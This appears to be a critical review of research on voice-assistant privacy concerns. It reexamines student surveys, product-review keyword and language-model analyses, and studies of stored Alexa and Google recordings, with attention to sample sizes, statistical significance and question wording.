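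The survey counts the student who worried about saying credit card details aloud under data collection. This student may have objected to Amazon having the card number, but it is at least as plausible that they feared a thief would get it. One participant in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, feared that storing such details could lead to fraud. If the student meant the same thing, hacking would have nine students and data collection seven, instead of eight each.

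The category "Respecting the user's privacy" does not specify a threat. The student quoted values keeping information private but does not say who might take it or what might happen to it. Manikonda and colleagues acknowledge that students in this category gave little detail. The category may be a product of the questionnaire, whose last question asked how the device could better respect users' privacy. It would be safer to describe these three answers as too vague to classify than as a separate kind of worry.

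The creepiness category has only two students, and the paper quotes two answers from it. One is "Its a bit creepy", followed by an ellipsis, and the other is "I do not like the fact that it can be used as evidence". The second student is worried about a specific and plausible consequence, since the same paper discusses an Arkansas murder case in which a court ordered Amazon to hand over recordings from an Echo. If creepiness means unease without a definite harm, only one of the 51 students clearly belongs here, and even that student may have given a reason in the omitted text.

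The 4% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how many people find their assistant creepy, and weak evidence that few do. A student who felt uneasy and could think of a reason would probably have given it, and the coders would then have put the answer in another category.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

Hacking's interval of 8 to 28% overlaps with creepiness's interval of 1 to 13%. Overlap alone does not settle whether two shares differ, so it is better to compare them directly. Suppose that no student fell into both categories. Ten students then chose one or the other, eight for hacking and two for creepiness. If the two worries were equally common, this would be like tossing a fair coin ten times. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

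p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 0.11

where 1, 10 and 45 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads. Researchers conventionally want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant. This comparison falls short even though it takes the most common category and the least common one, a choice that makes the difference look more impressive than it is. For hacking against constant listening, eight students against five, p is 0.58.

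The same reasoning applies to all seven categories. If the 35 students had been equally likely to fall into any of them, the expected number in each would be five. A chi-squared test, which measures how far counts depart from what was expected, gives a p-value of about 0.30. This means that counts at least this uneven would turn up in about three in ten such surveys if all seven worries were equally common. A survey of 51 students is therefore too small to rank the worries, though some may still be more common than others. With twice as many students and the same percentages, hacking would have led creepiness by 16 to 4, and the p-value for that difference would have been about 0.01.

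The evidence is stronger for the share of students with any concern, which has an interval of 55 to 80%. A majority of similar students therefore probably had at least one worry. But all these calculations account only for chance in who was sampled. They don't correct for the researchers' recruitment of young, mostly male science students on a university campus, or for answers put in the wrong category.

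The survey's list of concerns is more reliable than its ranking of them. Campbell and colleagues held five focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24, who were similar in age to the students. Participants consistently worried about constant listening, and they were unsure where their data went and whether collection continued when a device seemed to be off. "I worry about what happens to the recording of your voice", one said. Only three of the 51 students fell into the storage category, but storage was part of the first theme in the Canadian study.

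This is not good evidence that storage concerns have grown since 2017, because the Canadians had a moderator who asked about privacy risks, and each could pick up on what the others said. They also talked about assistants on phones, and some did not use voice assistants at all. It is more likely that people mention storage when they have time to get past their first thought. One participant did not "really care" how companies used the data and took no precautions.

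### Telling people that the device always listens

Manikonda and colleagues also tested whether learning about constant listening made students more worried. The students rated their concern from 1 to 5, said whether they knew that the device was always on and listening, and then rated their concern again. Ten (19.6%) had not known. After the researchers told them, five of the ten gave a higher rating. Some increases were large, such as from 1 to 3 or from 2 to 5. The students whose ratings rose also had not known that they could mute the microphone.

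The researchers conclude from this that users' concern increased once they learned about the feature. This conclusion depends on the five of ten participants who raised their rating. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 24 to 76%, and even if none of the other five lowered their rating, the p-value would be 0.06.

The 41 students who already knew about constant listening could have served as a comparison group, but the paper does not report whether their second ratings differed from their first. If many of them also gave higher ratings the second time, the cause would probably be the questions and not the new information. Students who have just learned something about a device and must immediately rate their concern again can also guess which answer the researchers expect.

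The phrase "always listening" is also ambiguous, because some students may have thought it meant that the device records everything. Of the 57 Alexa owners surveyed for *In Alexa, We Trust. Or Do We?* (Gautam, 2022), 60% were inclined to think that the device recorded all their conversations.

Gautam's survey also compared owners' ratings before and after giving them information, but the information was much more alarming. The owners, mostly aged 19 to 22, read four scenarios. In one, detectives used a suspect's voice recordings in a murder case. In another, a German customer asked Amazon for his own recordings and received 1,700 of a stranger's. In the other two, a neighbour might control the device by shouting, and a six-year-old ordered a $160 doll's house.

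| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.05 | 3.37 |
| Safety | 4.49 | 3.67 |
| Comfort with the device on standby | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| Trust around private conversations | 3.31 | 2.60 |

All four falls were statistically significant, so this is stronger evidence that bad news can change how owners feel than the five students' ratings were. But it also lacks a comparison group, because everyone read the scenarios. Gautam acknowledges that the effect may not last.

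Information can reassure people too. One of the five owners Gautam interviewed had heard from a friend that Alexa listened to everything. After finding out that it recorded only what followed the wake word, she said, "I'm actually pretty comfortable with the privacy policies".

Seymour and Such tested explanations on a much larger scale. They wrote 24 descriptions of an imaginary assistant, varying how far it relied on online services and what kind of information the description included. Each participant read one and then rated statements about the device. People whose description added only privacy information were less concerned than those whose description added only information about reliability, which the researchers called "trust". The two groups' ratings of the likelihood of a privacy breach differed by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale.

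The content of the descriptions helps explain this. In the example Seymour and Such printed, the privacy information includes the fact that the provider stores recordings and uses them to personalise its services. The "trust" information includes a warning that the device may mishear something and accidentally record a conversation. An orderly account of what a company does with recordings may worry people less than a description of what can go wrong.

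But Seymour and Such are too quick to conclude that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns. They found significant differences between privacy explanations and explanations about reliability or security, but not between a description with privacy information and one that only explained how the assistant worked. Their results are compatible with privacy explanations having no effect and the warnings raising concern.

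The experiment cannot show what happens when people first learn about constant listening, because the basic description in the printed example already explains that the device keeps the last five seconds of sound and checks them for its wake phrase. A direct test would tell one group of owners only that the device is always listening, give a second group the explanation as well, and tell a third group nothing new. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that the bare statement worries people more than the explanation does. Respondents will probably report more concerns if a survey makes the bare statement before asking about them.

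### The mute button

Twenty-four of the students (47%) said they muted the microphone, and 15 (29.4%) said they did not. The other 12 (reported as 23.6%) did not know they could. Of the 39 who knew they could mute it, 62% did.

That is a high rate. According to Gautam's summary, *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) found that owners rarely used their speakers' privacy controls. Students of technical subjects may be more willing to use them, but the wording of the question could also explain the difference. The survey paper does not report how often the students muted their devices, so a student who pressed the button once may count the same as one who pressed it every evening.

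Not all 24 students who muted the microphone did so for privacy. Their reasons included background conversations, not needing the device at the time, and unwanted responses from the device. One student had become wary after watching a film about Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US government. The paper doesn't report how many students gave each reason, so anywhere from a few to nearly all of the 24 could have muted for privacy.

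In Gautam's survey, 36% did not know they could mute their device, and 82% did not know how long recordings stayed in the cloud. The muting figure is easier to interpret, and it may be higher among other owners.

Some owners leave the microphone on because they do not believe that the mute button works. One participant in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* said, "I didn't trust the mute button… I just unplug the speaker." According to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026), many owners switch the whole device off when they want to be certain, partly because a mute button does not show how it stops the microphone from capturing sound. They must then wait for the speaker to restart before using it again. In a survey that asks only about muting, these owners would appear to take no precautions.

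## What 109,536 product reviews say about privacy

Researchers asked the students in the 2018 survey to write about privacy, but people who review a speaker on a shopping site choose their own subject, and few choose privacy. Fruchter and Liccardi (2018) at MIT collected 109,536 reviews for *Consumer Attitudes Towards Privacy and Security in Home Assistants* and found at least one word related to privacy or security in 2,237 of them (2.04%). Some of those reviews weren't about either subject, and the search missed worries expressed in other words.

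### A search for 53 keywords

The reviews covered the Amazon Echo, Echo Dot and Echo Show, and the Google Home and Home Mini. Customers posted the reviews on the Amazon, Best Buy, Target and Walmart websites between November 2014 and January 2018. Fruchter and Liccardi kept only reviews by verified purchasers. The Echo Dot accounts for 77% of the reviews, so the overall figures mostly describe one model.

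The researchers drew up a dictionary of 53 keywords and used software that also recognises related forms of each word. Some keywords are obvious, such as "privacy", "surveillance" and "hack". Others, such as "NSA" and "Snowden", came from news coverage. They deliberately made the dictionary too broad, because at least two researchers would read each flagged review and could discard irrelevant ones. Many flagged reviews must have been irrelevant, because the list includes words such as "track", "damage" and "insurance". For example, the software could flag a review that praised the sound of a music track.

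It is unclear how many false alarms the researchers removed. They call 2,237 an upper bound, which suggests that some remain. The paper's percentages for the five devices don't match that total. The percentages in its table imply about 2,860 flagged reviews, and those in its chart imply about 2,590. The researchers may have calculated them at different stages of the clean-up, but they don't explain the difference.

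As a check, the researchers trained a topic model, which finds groups of words that often occur together and estimates how much each review draws on each group. It detected a privacy or security topic in 5,908 reviews (5.39%). But it could not distinguish digital security from physical security, so this count is weak evidence that the keywords missed thousands of worried customers.

### What the flagged reviews contain

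Fruchter and Liccardi give most of their results as shares of the 2,237 flagged reviews. The last column gives them as shares of all reviews. A review can count in more than one row.

| Content of the review | Reviews | Share of flagged reviews | Share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one keyword | 894 | 39.9% | 0.82% |
| Data | 214 | 9.6% | 0.20% |
| Creepiness | 134 | 5.9% | 0.12% |
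| The device as a "spy" | 55 | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| Unclear scope of data collection | 31 | 1.4% | 0.03% |

About one review in 500 raised concerns about data collection, and about one in 800 raised concerns about creepiness. Reviewers who wrote about data were often unsure what the device collected, and some wanted Amazon to say exactly what Alexa hears and saves. Under data collection, the researchers also quote a customer who expected that the cloud "will get hacked one of these days". They don't count worries about hacking separately, even though "hack" is one of their keywords.

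Fruchter and Liccardi describe reviewers whose device had crossed a personal limit, such as a parent who heard a recording of their son talking and unplugged the device the next day. They say such stories were especially common in the 894 reviews with more than one keyword, but they don't report how many reviews told one.

The topic model classed 1,584 of the flagged reviews (70.8%) as positive, and 99 of these still discussed creepiness or a personal limit. One customer wrote, "Let em spy. I like the convenience more than my privacy". The researchers call the number of people who accepted less privacy for convenience "substantial", but even if all 99 did, they would account for only 4.4% of the flagged reviews.

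The Echo Show was the only one of the five devices with a camera and a screen. The keywords flagged 7.2% of its reviews according to the table, or 6.1% according to the text. The next highest share was 2.8%, for the Google Home. Just over 100 Echo Show reviews (2.05%) discussed the camera, video calling or Drop In, a feature that lets approved contacts connect to the device without anyone answering. The researchers believe worries about these features explain the Echo Show's higher share. These worries probably explain part of the difference, but without those reviews the share would still be about 4%.

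### Worries that the keywords miss

The dictionary includes "creepy", "hack" and "storage", but not "listen", "record", "microphone" or "eavesdrop". One four-star reviewer, quoted by Manikonda and colleagues, held back the fifth star over "the privacy concerns, since it is always listening". The MIT search would find that review because it contains "privacy", but would miss one that complained only that the speaker was always listening.

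The choice of words on the list affects which worries look common. Because "creepy" is on it, every review that uses the word is in the sample, while a review that objects to eavesdropping is included only if it also uses a listed word. The study therefore can't show whether creepiness or eavesdropping was a more common complaint.

*LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (Protick, Peddinti and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the dictionary misses by testing it on 490 Amazon reviews of speakers, fitness trackers and security cameras, half of which expressed a privacy or security concern. The dictionary found 62.4% of the concerns (its recall), and 95.0% of the reviews it flagged did contain one (its precision). The recall is probably an overestimate, because most of the test reviews came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Unveiling Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns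 Regarding Smart Home IoT Products* (2024), which also used keywords to find concerns.

They also labelled 300 random reviews, of which only eight expressed a concern. All seven keyword dictionaries they tested on these reviews had a precision below 20% and a recall below 50%. Precision falls when concerns are rare. In the first test, the MIT dictionary wrongly flagged eight of 245 ordinary reviews, or about 3%. If 27 of 1,000 typical reviews expressed a concern, it would find about 17 of the 27 and, at the same error rate, wrongly flag about 32 other reviews, so only about a third of the flagged reviews would be relevant.

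The random sample may understate the MIT dictionary's accuracy. A third of the sampled reviews were for security cameras, where "security" and "monitor" describe what the product does. Those words should cause fewer false positives in speaker reviews.

### A language model in place of keywords

Protick and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, then trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to recognise privacy concerns however reviewers worded them. In the random sample, it detected seven of the eight concerns and produced two false positives. It then detected concerns in 847 (2.64%) of 32,069 smart speaker reviews collected from Amazon in May 2023.

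They say this is 29% more than the MIT share and attribute the difference to their method's better recall. But the MIT figure combines four retailers. On Amazon alone, the keywords had flagged 2.4% of Echo reviews and 2.6% of Echo Dot reviews, almost the same as the language model's result. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since the keyword count includes irrelevant reviews and misses real concerns. Still, neither method flagged more than a few per cent of speaker reviews as mentioning privacy or security.

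A second model sorted the concerns into 28 themes, and a review could have several.

| Theme | Speaker reviews | Share of the 847 | Share of all speaker reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 501 | 59% | 1.56% |
| Authentication | 302 | 36% | 0.94% |
| Authorization | 288 | 34% | 0.90% |
| Data security and data theft | 212 | 25% | 0.66% |
| Data collection | 137 | 16% | 0.43% |
| Data management and storage | 21 | 2% | 0.07% |

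Surveillance appears in 59% of the speaker reviews that raise a concern. The paper's text gives the figure as 17% of the reviews, but that is surveillance's share of all the theme labels. The theme includes fears of constant listening, which the MIT study did not count separately. It is broader than eavesdropping because the researchers trained the model to include even a phrase as vague as "privacy violation".

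In the authentication and authorization category, reviewers described scammers getting into their accounts or devices. One customer let a "virtual assistant" take control of their computer while setting up the speaker, and two days later received calls about fraudulent charges. This resembles the hacking concern, except that the intruder tricked the customer instead of breaking in.

Creepiness, one of the three main concerns in the MIT study, is not among the 28 themes, which Protick and colleagues took from existing classifications of security and privacy problems. Its absence from their ranking does not show that users stopped finding speakers creepy.

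In the later reviews, 71% of the 847 reviewers who raised a privacy concern still gave four or five stars, compared with 83% of the others. Protick and colleagues report no correlation between concerns and ratings for speakers, but one-star ratings were twice as common among reviewers with a concern (11% against 5.5%).

### Words near "privacy issues"

Manikonda and colleagues, who ran the student survey, also collected 31,235 reviews of the Echo and 6,150 of the Google Home from Amazon, Best Buy and Google Search. They counted four or five stars as positive and anything lower as negative. They then used Word2Vec, a program that represents each word by numbers learned from the words around it, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. These were the words closest to "privacy issues":

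| Device | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | lack, serious, conversation, disappointed, problem, unplug, issue, trouble, hate | failure, security, serious, unplugged, stuck, lack, returning, sadly |
| Google Home | noise, problem | returned |

"Unplug" and "returning" suggest that privacy led some customers to stop using the device. But most of the other words could appear in any complaint. "Problem", "trouble" and "failure" resemble "issues" whether the customer is writing about privacy or poor wifi, so the program may have matched words to "issues" more than to "privacy".

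The researchers conclude from the Echo's longer lists of related words that it attracted more privacy concerns than the Google Home. But the length of a list doesn't measure how many reviewers complained, and the researchers had only 655 negative Google Home reviews to learn from, compared with 4,833 for the Echo.

The MIT figures don't support the idea that Google's customers were more relaxed about privacy; if anything, they suggest the opposite. At Best Buy, which sold both brands, the keywords flagged 2.9% of Google Home reviews, 1.8% of Echo Dot reviews and 1.5% of Echo reviews. Fruchter and Liccardi say that the shares did not differ significantly between devices other than the Show, but with 8,430 Google Home reviews and 18,437 Dot reviews, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. It may come from false alarms instead of real worries.

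### The murder case and the rise in complaints

On December 27, 2016, Fortune reported that Arkansas police had obtained a search warrant for the Echo of a man they suspected of killing a friend (Higginbotham, 2016). Manikonda and colleagues noticed that privacy concerns had become more common in Echo reviews since that month, mainly in negative reviews. They suggest that news stories played a key role.

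They also write that the court ordered Amazon to hand over the recordings, but they omit how the dispute ended. Amazon contested the prosecutors' request for months, according to Courthouse News, and dropped its challenge in March 2017 only because the Echo's owner agreed to release the recordings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a judge dismissed the murder charge that November.

Some reviewers clearly had the case in mind. In January 2017, one mentioned "the recent court revelations". In May, another who had returned an Echo over privacy wrote, "Now judges are issuing subpoenas in court cases for Echo records". Fruchter and Liccardi also quote a customer who feared that the case would lead to further invasions of privacy. These people may have been worried already and used the case as an example.

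Christmas sales could also explain the rise. On the day of the Fortune story, Amazon (2016) announced that holiday sales of Echo devices had grown more than ninefold in a year. The many new owners would have written more reviews, including more about privacy, even if owners were no more worried than before. Protick and colleagues found that complaints about surveillance by smart speakers tend to jump in January, in reviews that often mention gifts and Christmas. We would therefore expect a rise beginning in late December even without the murder case.

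Higher sales alone would not explain why the rise was mainly in negative reviews. But privacy concerns may lead people to give lower ratings, and the mix of owners was also changing. People who sought out an Echo in 2015 were probably keener on the idea than people who received one as a gift in 2016.

News can draw attention to privacy. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Smart speakers & privacy choices*, Google searches for "Alexa privacy" peaked in April 2019, when Bloomberg reported that Amazon employees listened to recordings. But searching for a story is much easier than returning a speaker, and a reader may search out of curiosity.

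Calculating privacy complaints as a share of each month's reviews would separate the two explanations. News would be the more likely cause if the share jumped after the story and fell as coverage faded, and sales would be if the share stayed level while the number of complaints grew. Manikonda and colleagues show the trend in charts but give no monthly figures in the text, and they acknowledge that they may have collected some reviews more than once. It is reasonable to think the case prompted some complaints, but they have not shown that it caused the rise.

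### What silence in a review means

Only about 2% of reviews mention privacy or security, but this figure doesn't measure how many owners are concerned. Most people use reviews to tell other shoppers whether the product works, and many write them soon after getting the device, before they have found an accidental recording in their history. When researchers asked the students directly, about two-thirds had a concern. Fruchter and Liccardi conclude that reviewers tend not to discuss privacy, and leave open whether customers are unaware of the issues, disregard them or don't report them.

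Nearly all reviewers have acquired the device, so the reviews also leave out people who refused to buy one because of the microphone. By keeping only verified purchases, Fruchter and Liccardi probably also excluded most people who received a speaker as a gift and never had to decide that they were comfortable with it. Concerns may also vary by country. The 2024 keyword study found them more common in reviews on Amazon's US site than on its UK site.

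Unprompted reviews are more useful for finding problems that researchers might not think to ask about. One customer quoted by Protick and colleagues bought an Echo for their mother and found that each could see the other's requests, although they had separate accounts. None of the five recurring concerns quite covers this, because the requests were visible to a relative rather than to a hacker or the company. Reviewers also described how they responded to their concerns. Across speakers, trackers and cameras, 321 of the 4,896 reviewers with a concern (6.6%) said they had stopped using, replaced or uninstalled the product.

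Forum discussions are unprompted too, but privacy comes up more often in them. In *It's up to the Consumer to be Smart*, Li, Sun and colleagues studied a Reddit forum for smart home enthusiasts. Because people use such varied terms for privacy and security, the researchers trained a language model to find possible threads instead of using keywords. The model selected 7,255 of 46,637 threads. The researchers sampled 303 of these and found that 180 were relevant, which implies that roughly 9% of all the threads touched on security or privacy. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2% of reviews, because a thread contains about 13 comments on average and any of them could raise the subject. Li and colleagues also expect the forum's members to know and care more about smart homes than most people do.

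No comparable count seems to exist yet for Alexa+, only press reports such as Ticong's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (2026), which covers complaints on Reddit about opting out. The reviews that Protick and colleagues used in their 2026 paper predate Alexa+ by almost two years. A new count would be harder than the earlier ones because in 2023 Amazon lowered the limit on how many reviews researchers could collect, from 5,000 to 100.

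## Owners asked about their own stored recordings

Few people bring up storage unprompted. Three of the 51 students in the 2018 survey mentioned it, as did 21 of more than 32,000 speaker reviews. Owners may not mind what happens to their recordings, or they may not know that the companies keep them. In February 2019, Malkin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 116 American owners and played them recordings that Amazon or Google had stored from their own homes.

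### A survey built around real recordings

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants had to have owned their speaker for at least a month and used it at least 30 times. About 69% had an Alexa device and the rest had a Google one. The participants' median age was 34, and the median participant had 1,850 stored interactions for the researchers to choose from.

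Participants installed a browser extension that fetched the list of interactions from their Amazon or Google account. It chose up to five recordings at random and played them during the survey, without sending them to the researchers. For each one, participants said who was speaking, how long the company should be allowed to keep the recording, and whether they would delete it. Asking about specific recordings is better than asking about recordings in general, because people may feel differently about a weather request than about a snatch of family conversation.

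However, the extension probably put off some of the most worried owners, because someone who distrusts Amazon may also refuse to install a stranger's software that reads their Alexa history. One participant called installing it a "bigger leap of trust" than using the speaker. The survey also left out household members who had no control over the device.

The researchers did not mention privacy in the advertisement and asked about privacy concerns only at the end. Agreement between the two coders averaged 0.795. It was lowest (0.694) for the kinds of recordings people wanted the assistant to screen out and highest (0.918) for how they felt about relatives reviewing their requests. The paper gives no separate score for the question about past privacy concerns.

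### Concerns from before the survey

Only 28.3% of participants, or about 33 people, said they had ever had a privacy concern about their speaker. For a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 21 to 37%. This is far below the two-thirds found among the students, but the two groups were asked different questions.

These concerns often began with an accidental activation. One owner, whose speaker sometimes started without the wake word, said this "did leave me a bit uneasy". Owners also commonly worried that the device might always be listening. One wondered whether it was recording everything for government agencies, and another doubted that either company would protect privacy if surveillance was profitable. Two suspected that recordings had influenced the advertisements they saw. One of them said that products came up in Amazon's recommendations after conversations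 that hadn't involved Alexa. A young Canadian interviewed by Campbell and colleagues similarly said that rackets appeared on Facebook Marketplace about an hour after a voice interaction. Neither account shows that the assistant was responsible.

Malkin and colleagues don't report how many people had each concern, so their results can't be used to rank the concerns precisely.

The worry about accidental activation was realistic. Participants judged that more than 10% of the recordings they heard were unintended, including television, noise and people who weren't talking to the device. The true share was probably higher, because the extension used by Malkin and colleagues skipped recordings that the assistant had already marked as mistakes. *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later counted recordings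 of this kind. In the histories of seven Alexa users, Alexa had marked between 6% and 25% of recordings as unintended or impossible to understand.

The Berkeley question also asked whether people had had concerns "in the past", so someone who first became uneasy on hearing a recording ten minutes earlier could truthfully answer no. While only 18.6% of participants had taken any steps to protect their privacy before the survey, 23.8% said they planned to do so because of something they had learned from it. The 28.3% therefore measures concern among owners, many of whom did not yet know the facts.

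### What owners knew about storage

At the time, both companies kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Of the 116 participants, 56 (48.3%) answered correctly when asked what happened to their audio. Another 48 (41.4%) thought the company saved it only temporarily, five thought it wasn't saved at all, and seven didn't know. So about nine in ten knew that the company saved their audio.

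Far fewer knew what they could do about it:

| | People | Share of all 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they could review past recordings | 51 | 44% |
| Also knew they could delete them | 28 | 24% |
| Had ever deleted one | 9 | 8% |
| Deleted recordings regularly | 1 | 1% |

Three-quarters of owners did not know they could delete recordings, so the last two rows don't show that owners were happy with permanent storage. Another 19 people knew they could delete recordings but had never done so. Those who explained why said there was nothing they needed to delete, and one described the household's uses of Alexa as "extremely mundane".

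Participants then rated how acceptable it was for the company to keep each recording for different lengths of time. They found one week acceptable for 90.8% of recordings and one year acceptable for 57.7%. They found keeping recordings forever unacceptable for 47.4%, which doesn't match the "over half" in the paper's introduction. These are percentages of recordings, not people. The other 52.6% include neutral ratings, so owners didn't necessarily approve of keeping those recordings forever.

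When participants chose a storage period, 25.8% preferred the existing policy of keeping recordings until the owner deleted them. Another 9.5% would have left the choice to the company. The rest wanted a fixed limit, with a median of 28 days. Most participants (77.8%) said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it.

Both companies now offer a three-month limit on storing recordings, but 49.1% of participants wanted a shorter one. De Clark and colleagues found that turning off Alexa's voice history may take up to 36 hours to take effect.

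### Reasons for deleting a recording

Given the choice, 52 participants (44.8%) would have deleted at least one of the recordings they heard, including 16 who would have deleted them all. The other 64 would have kept everything. The paper reports the reasons for deleting as percentages of the 52, not of all 116 participants. The counts below are calculated from those percentages, and one person could give several reasons.

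| Reason | People | Share of the 52 | Share of all 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need to keep it | 18 | 34.6% | 15.5% |
| Doesn't want anything stored | 13 | 25.0% | 11.2% |
| Not meant for the assistant | 8 | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| A child's voice | 7 | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Not useful to the company | 5 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| A guest's voice | 4 | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Private content | 3 | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| Could help the company build a profile | 3 | 5.8% | 2.6% |

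Not all of these reasons are worries. Someone who deletes a recording because "it has no value to me" may just be tidying up. The 13 people who didn't want anything stored are better evidence of concern about storage. They also tended to delete several recordings each, so their objection accounts for 35.2% of the recordings participants wanted to delete, more than any other reason.

Objections to storage were much more prominent in these answers than among the concerns people remembered having, although a question about deletion naturally prompts answers about storage and is easy to say yes to. One owner, who had not known about the recordings, would "prefer that they be deleted". Others wanted to keep theirs because they thought the recordings helped the assistant understand them.

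Malkin and colleagues found that 80 of 116 participants took an all-or-nothing approach to deleting their recordings. The other 36 (31%) wanted to delete some and keep others. One person kept a basic request because it revealed nothing personal, but would have deleted another that showed their interests. These owners can't give a single answer to a general question about whether they worry about storage, because their answer depends on the recording.

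### Children, guests and the rest of the household

Some of the strongest reactions were to other people's voices. "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording", one participant wrote. Another was upset that a company had stored a granddaughter's voice, though children's requests were often as harmless as adults'. A third participant said children were too young to understand or consent. When asked what the assistant should automatically screen out, 15.5% named children and 5.8% named guests.

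Malkin and colleagues conclude that people seem more protective of others' privacy than of their own, and they suggest testing this directly. Their deletion figures support the conclusion only weakly. The published percentages imply that participants heard about 550 recordings and wanted to delete 142, or 25.7%. At least about 37 recordings were of children, and participants cited a child's voice as a reason for deleting about 12 of them, or roughly a third. They cited a guest's voice for about six of the 24 recordings of guests, or a quarter. Neither rate is strikingly high compared with the overall rate. The rates are also rough, because parents may have wanted to delete some children's recordings for other reasons. Perhaps a minority of owners feel strongly about recordings of other people, while most treat them like any others.

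Stored recordings can also let household members review one another's requests. Most participants (76.7%) had no concerns about this, and some said their relatives would be bored. But 25.2% would have been uncomfortable, including a parent who had ordered Christmas presents through the speaker. Most participants (71.6%) believed nobody else at home could see the recordings. Many of them had also said that someone else in the household had the app, so up to 27.6% of all participants may have been wrong about who had access.

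This worry also arises with products other than speakers. In *Users' Activity Logs*, Alashwali (2026) reanalysed 2021 interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia. One feared that somebody could get into her account and see her searches, and she was more concerned about "someone I know" than about Google. A researcher coding the interviews would probably label this as hacking, although she feared an acquaintance rather than a criminal stranger.

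### Human reviewers and advertising

Participants rated quality checks by a computer unacceptable for 15.3% of recordings, and checks by an employee unacceptable for 31.3%. Amazon's employees were already listening to some recordings, but this did not become public until two months after the survey. So few owners could have named it as a concern, although one had wondered whether anyone reviewed the recordings.

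The gap between what people volunteered and what they objected to was even wider for advertising:

| Use of the recording | Participants' verdict |
|---|---|
| Improving the assistant | Acceptable for 74.0% of recordings |
| New features from the same company | Acceptable for 66.1% |
| Promotional offers from the same company | Unacceptable for 48.7% |
| New features from other companies | Unacceptable for 49.7% |
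| Promotional offers from other companies | Unacceptable for 64.6% |

Only two people had mentioned advertising when describing their past concerns. Participants answered much the same way when asked about using only the transcript, so they objected mainly to the use rather than to anyone hearing their voices. Four participants suspected that "improving services" was a euphemism for advertising.

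These answers suggest that open-ended questions miss objections to data collection as well as to storage. An owner who has never considered that a company might use a recording for advertising won't list it as a concern, but may still object when somebody suggests it. However, owners who rate a use as unacceptable on a scale may not worry about it at home.

### Whether learning the facts creates the worry

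Owners may rarely mention storage because few understand it. The Berkeley survey fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, the 60 people who did not know about permanent storage should have objected more than the 56 who knew, but Malkin and colleagues don't report whether they did. If both groups objected equally, being asked about storage would explain their objections better than learning about it.

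Other research shows that many users don't fully know what their assistant stores and that some become uneasy when they find out. Cheng and Ramokapane (2025), in *Erasing the Echo*, interviewed 20 users of Alexa and Google Home, mostly students. Eleven did not know that the assistant stored their speech as text. One was alarmed to find out, and asked, "It has text transcripts too?" Eight worried that deletion might be incomplete or temporary, a concern that depends on knowing about deletion. In Alashwali's interviews, some people expressed concern only after learning about or seeing the activity Google had stored, and most wanted shorter retention periods than Google's defaults.

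Le and colleagues surveyed 100 American users of voice assistants, 78 of whom already thought that assistants kept recordings. At first, 83% of all participants thought an option to review their recordings was necessary. The researchers then described a case in which Alexa had recorded a private conversation. The case surprised and concerned 58% of participants, and when asked again, 92% thought the option was necessary.

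That is a modest rise, and it followed an example of eavesdropping rather than a plain statement about storage. The same survey suggests that a plain statement may have less effect. Twenty-two people thought assistants kept no recordings. After the researchers corrected them, only 14 thought a review option was necessary, compared with 69 of the 78 who already knew about the recordings. People who care about privacy may be more likely to find out about storage, in which case informing everyone else would not make them equally concerned.

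Asking people directly about storage has a clearer effect on how much concern they report. In *From Framework to Practice* (2026), a survey of young people, respondents rated their concern about long-term storage at 3.56 on average, close to the 3.62 for covert recording. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant meant to help people remember things, reports that 92% of those surveyed were concerned about a system keeping their conversation history, though 64% would accept an assistant that listened with their consent. Respondents may already have had these concerns or formed them only when asked.

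*Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that seeing stored data can reassure people. In the study, 153 American Google users looked through My Activity, the page where Google lists what it has saved about a person's searches, videos and other activity. A third reacted with surprise, and 35% said there was more than they had expected. But when they rated their concern again, it had fallen for 40% of participants, stayed the same for 45% and risen for only 15%.

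The researchers had no comparison group, and they asked about searches, videos and maps, not voice recordings. A list of old searches is probably less unsettling than a recording of a grandchild's voice. Still, the result casts serious doubt on the idea that people worry little only because they don't know what is stored. People can be surprised by how much a company has stored and relieved by how dull it is. Many of the Berkeley participants also found their recordings dull, but some of these people still wanted the company to delete the recordings sooner. Learning about storage may change what people want from a company more reliably than it makes them worry.

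Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, studied how people respond to seeing where their devices send data. They tested a theory that people are more satisfied with a product, and more likely to keep using it, when it meets their expectations. Like the dashboard study, this tests the storage explanation only indirectly, because the reports covered network traffic rather than stored audio.

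In the first study, 35 people used software that monitored the traffic from devices in their homes. Afterwards, 28 of them agreed at least somewhat that their expectations had been confirmed. Many of those expectations must have been neutral or negative, because beforehand only 11 of the 35 had agreed that their devices handled personal data in their best interests, while 15 had disagreed.

The second study was an experiment with 132 American users of smart speakers, televisions or cameras. Each saw a simulated report that appeared to describe their own device. Half the reports showed about 200 kilobytes of traffic to and from advertising companies, and the other half showed about ten times as much. The larger amount did not significantly increase concern about data collection. People who were more concerned beforehand were more willing to block the traffic.

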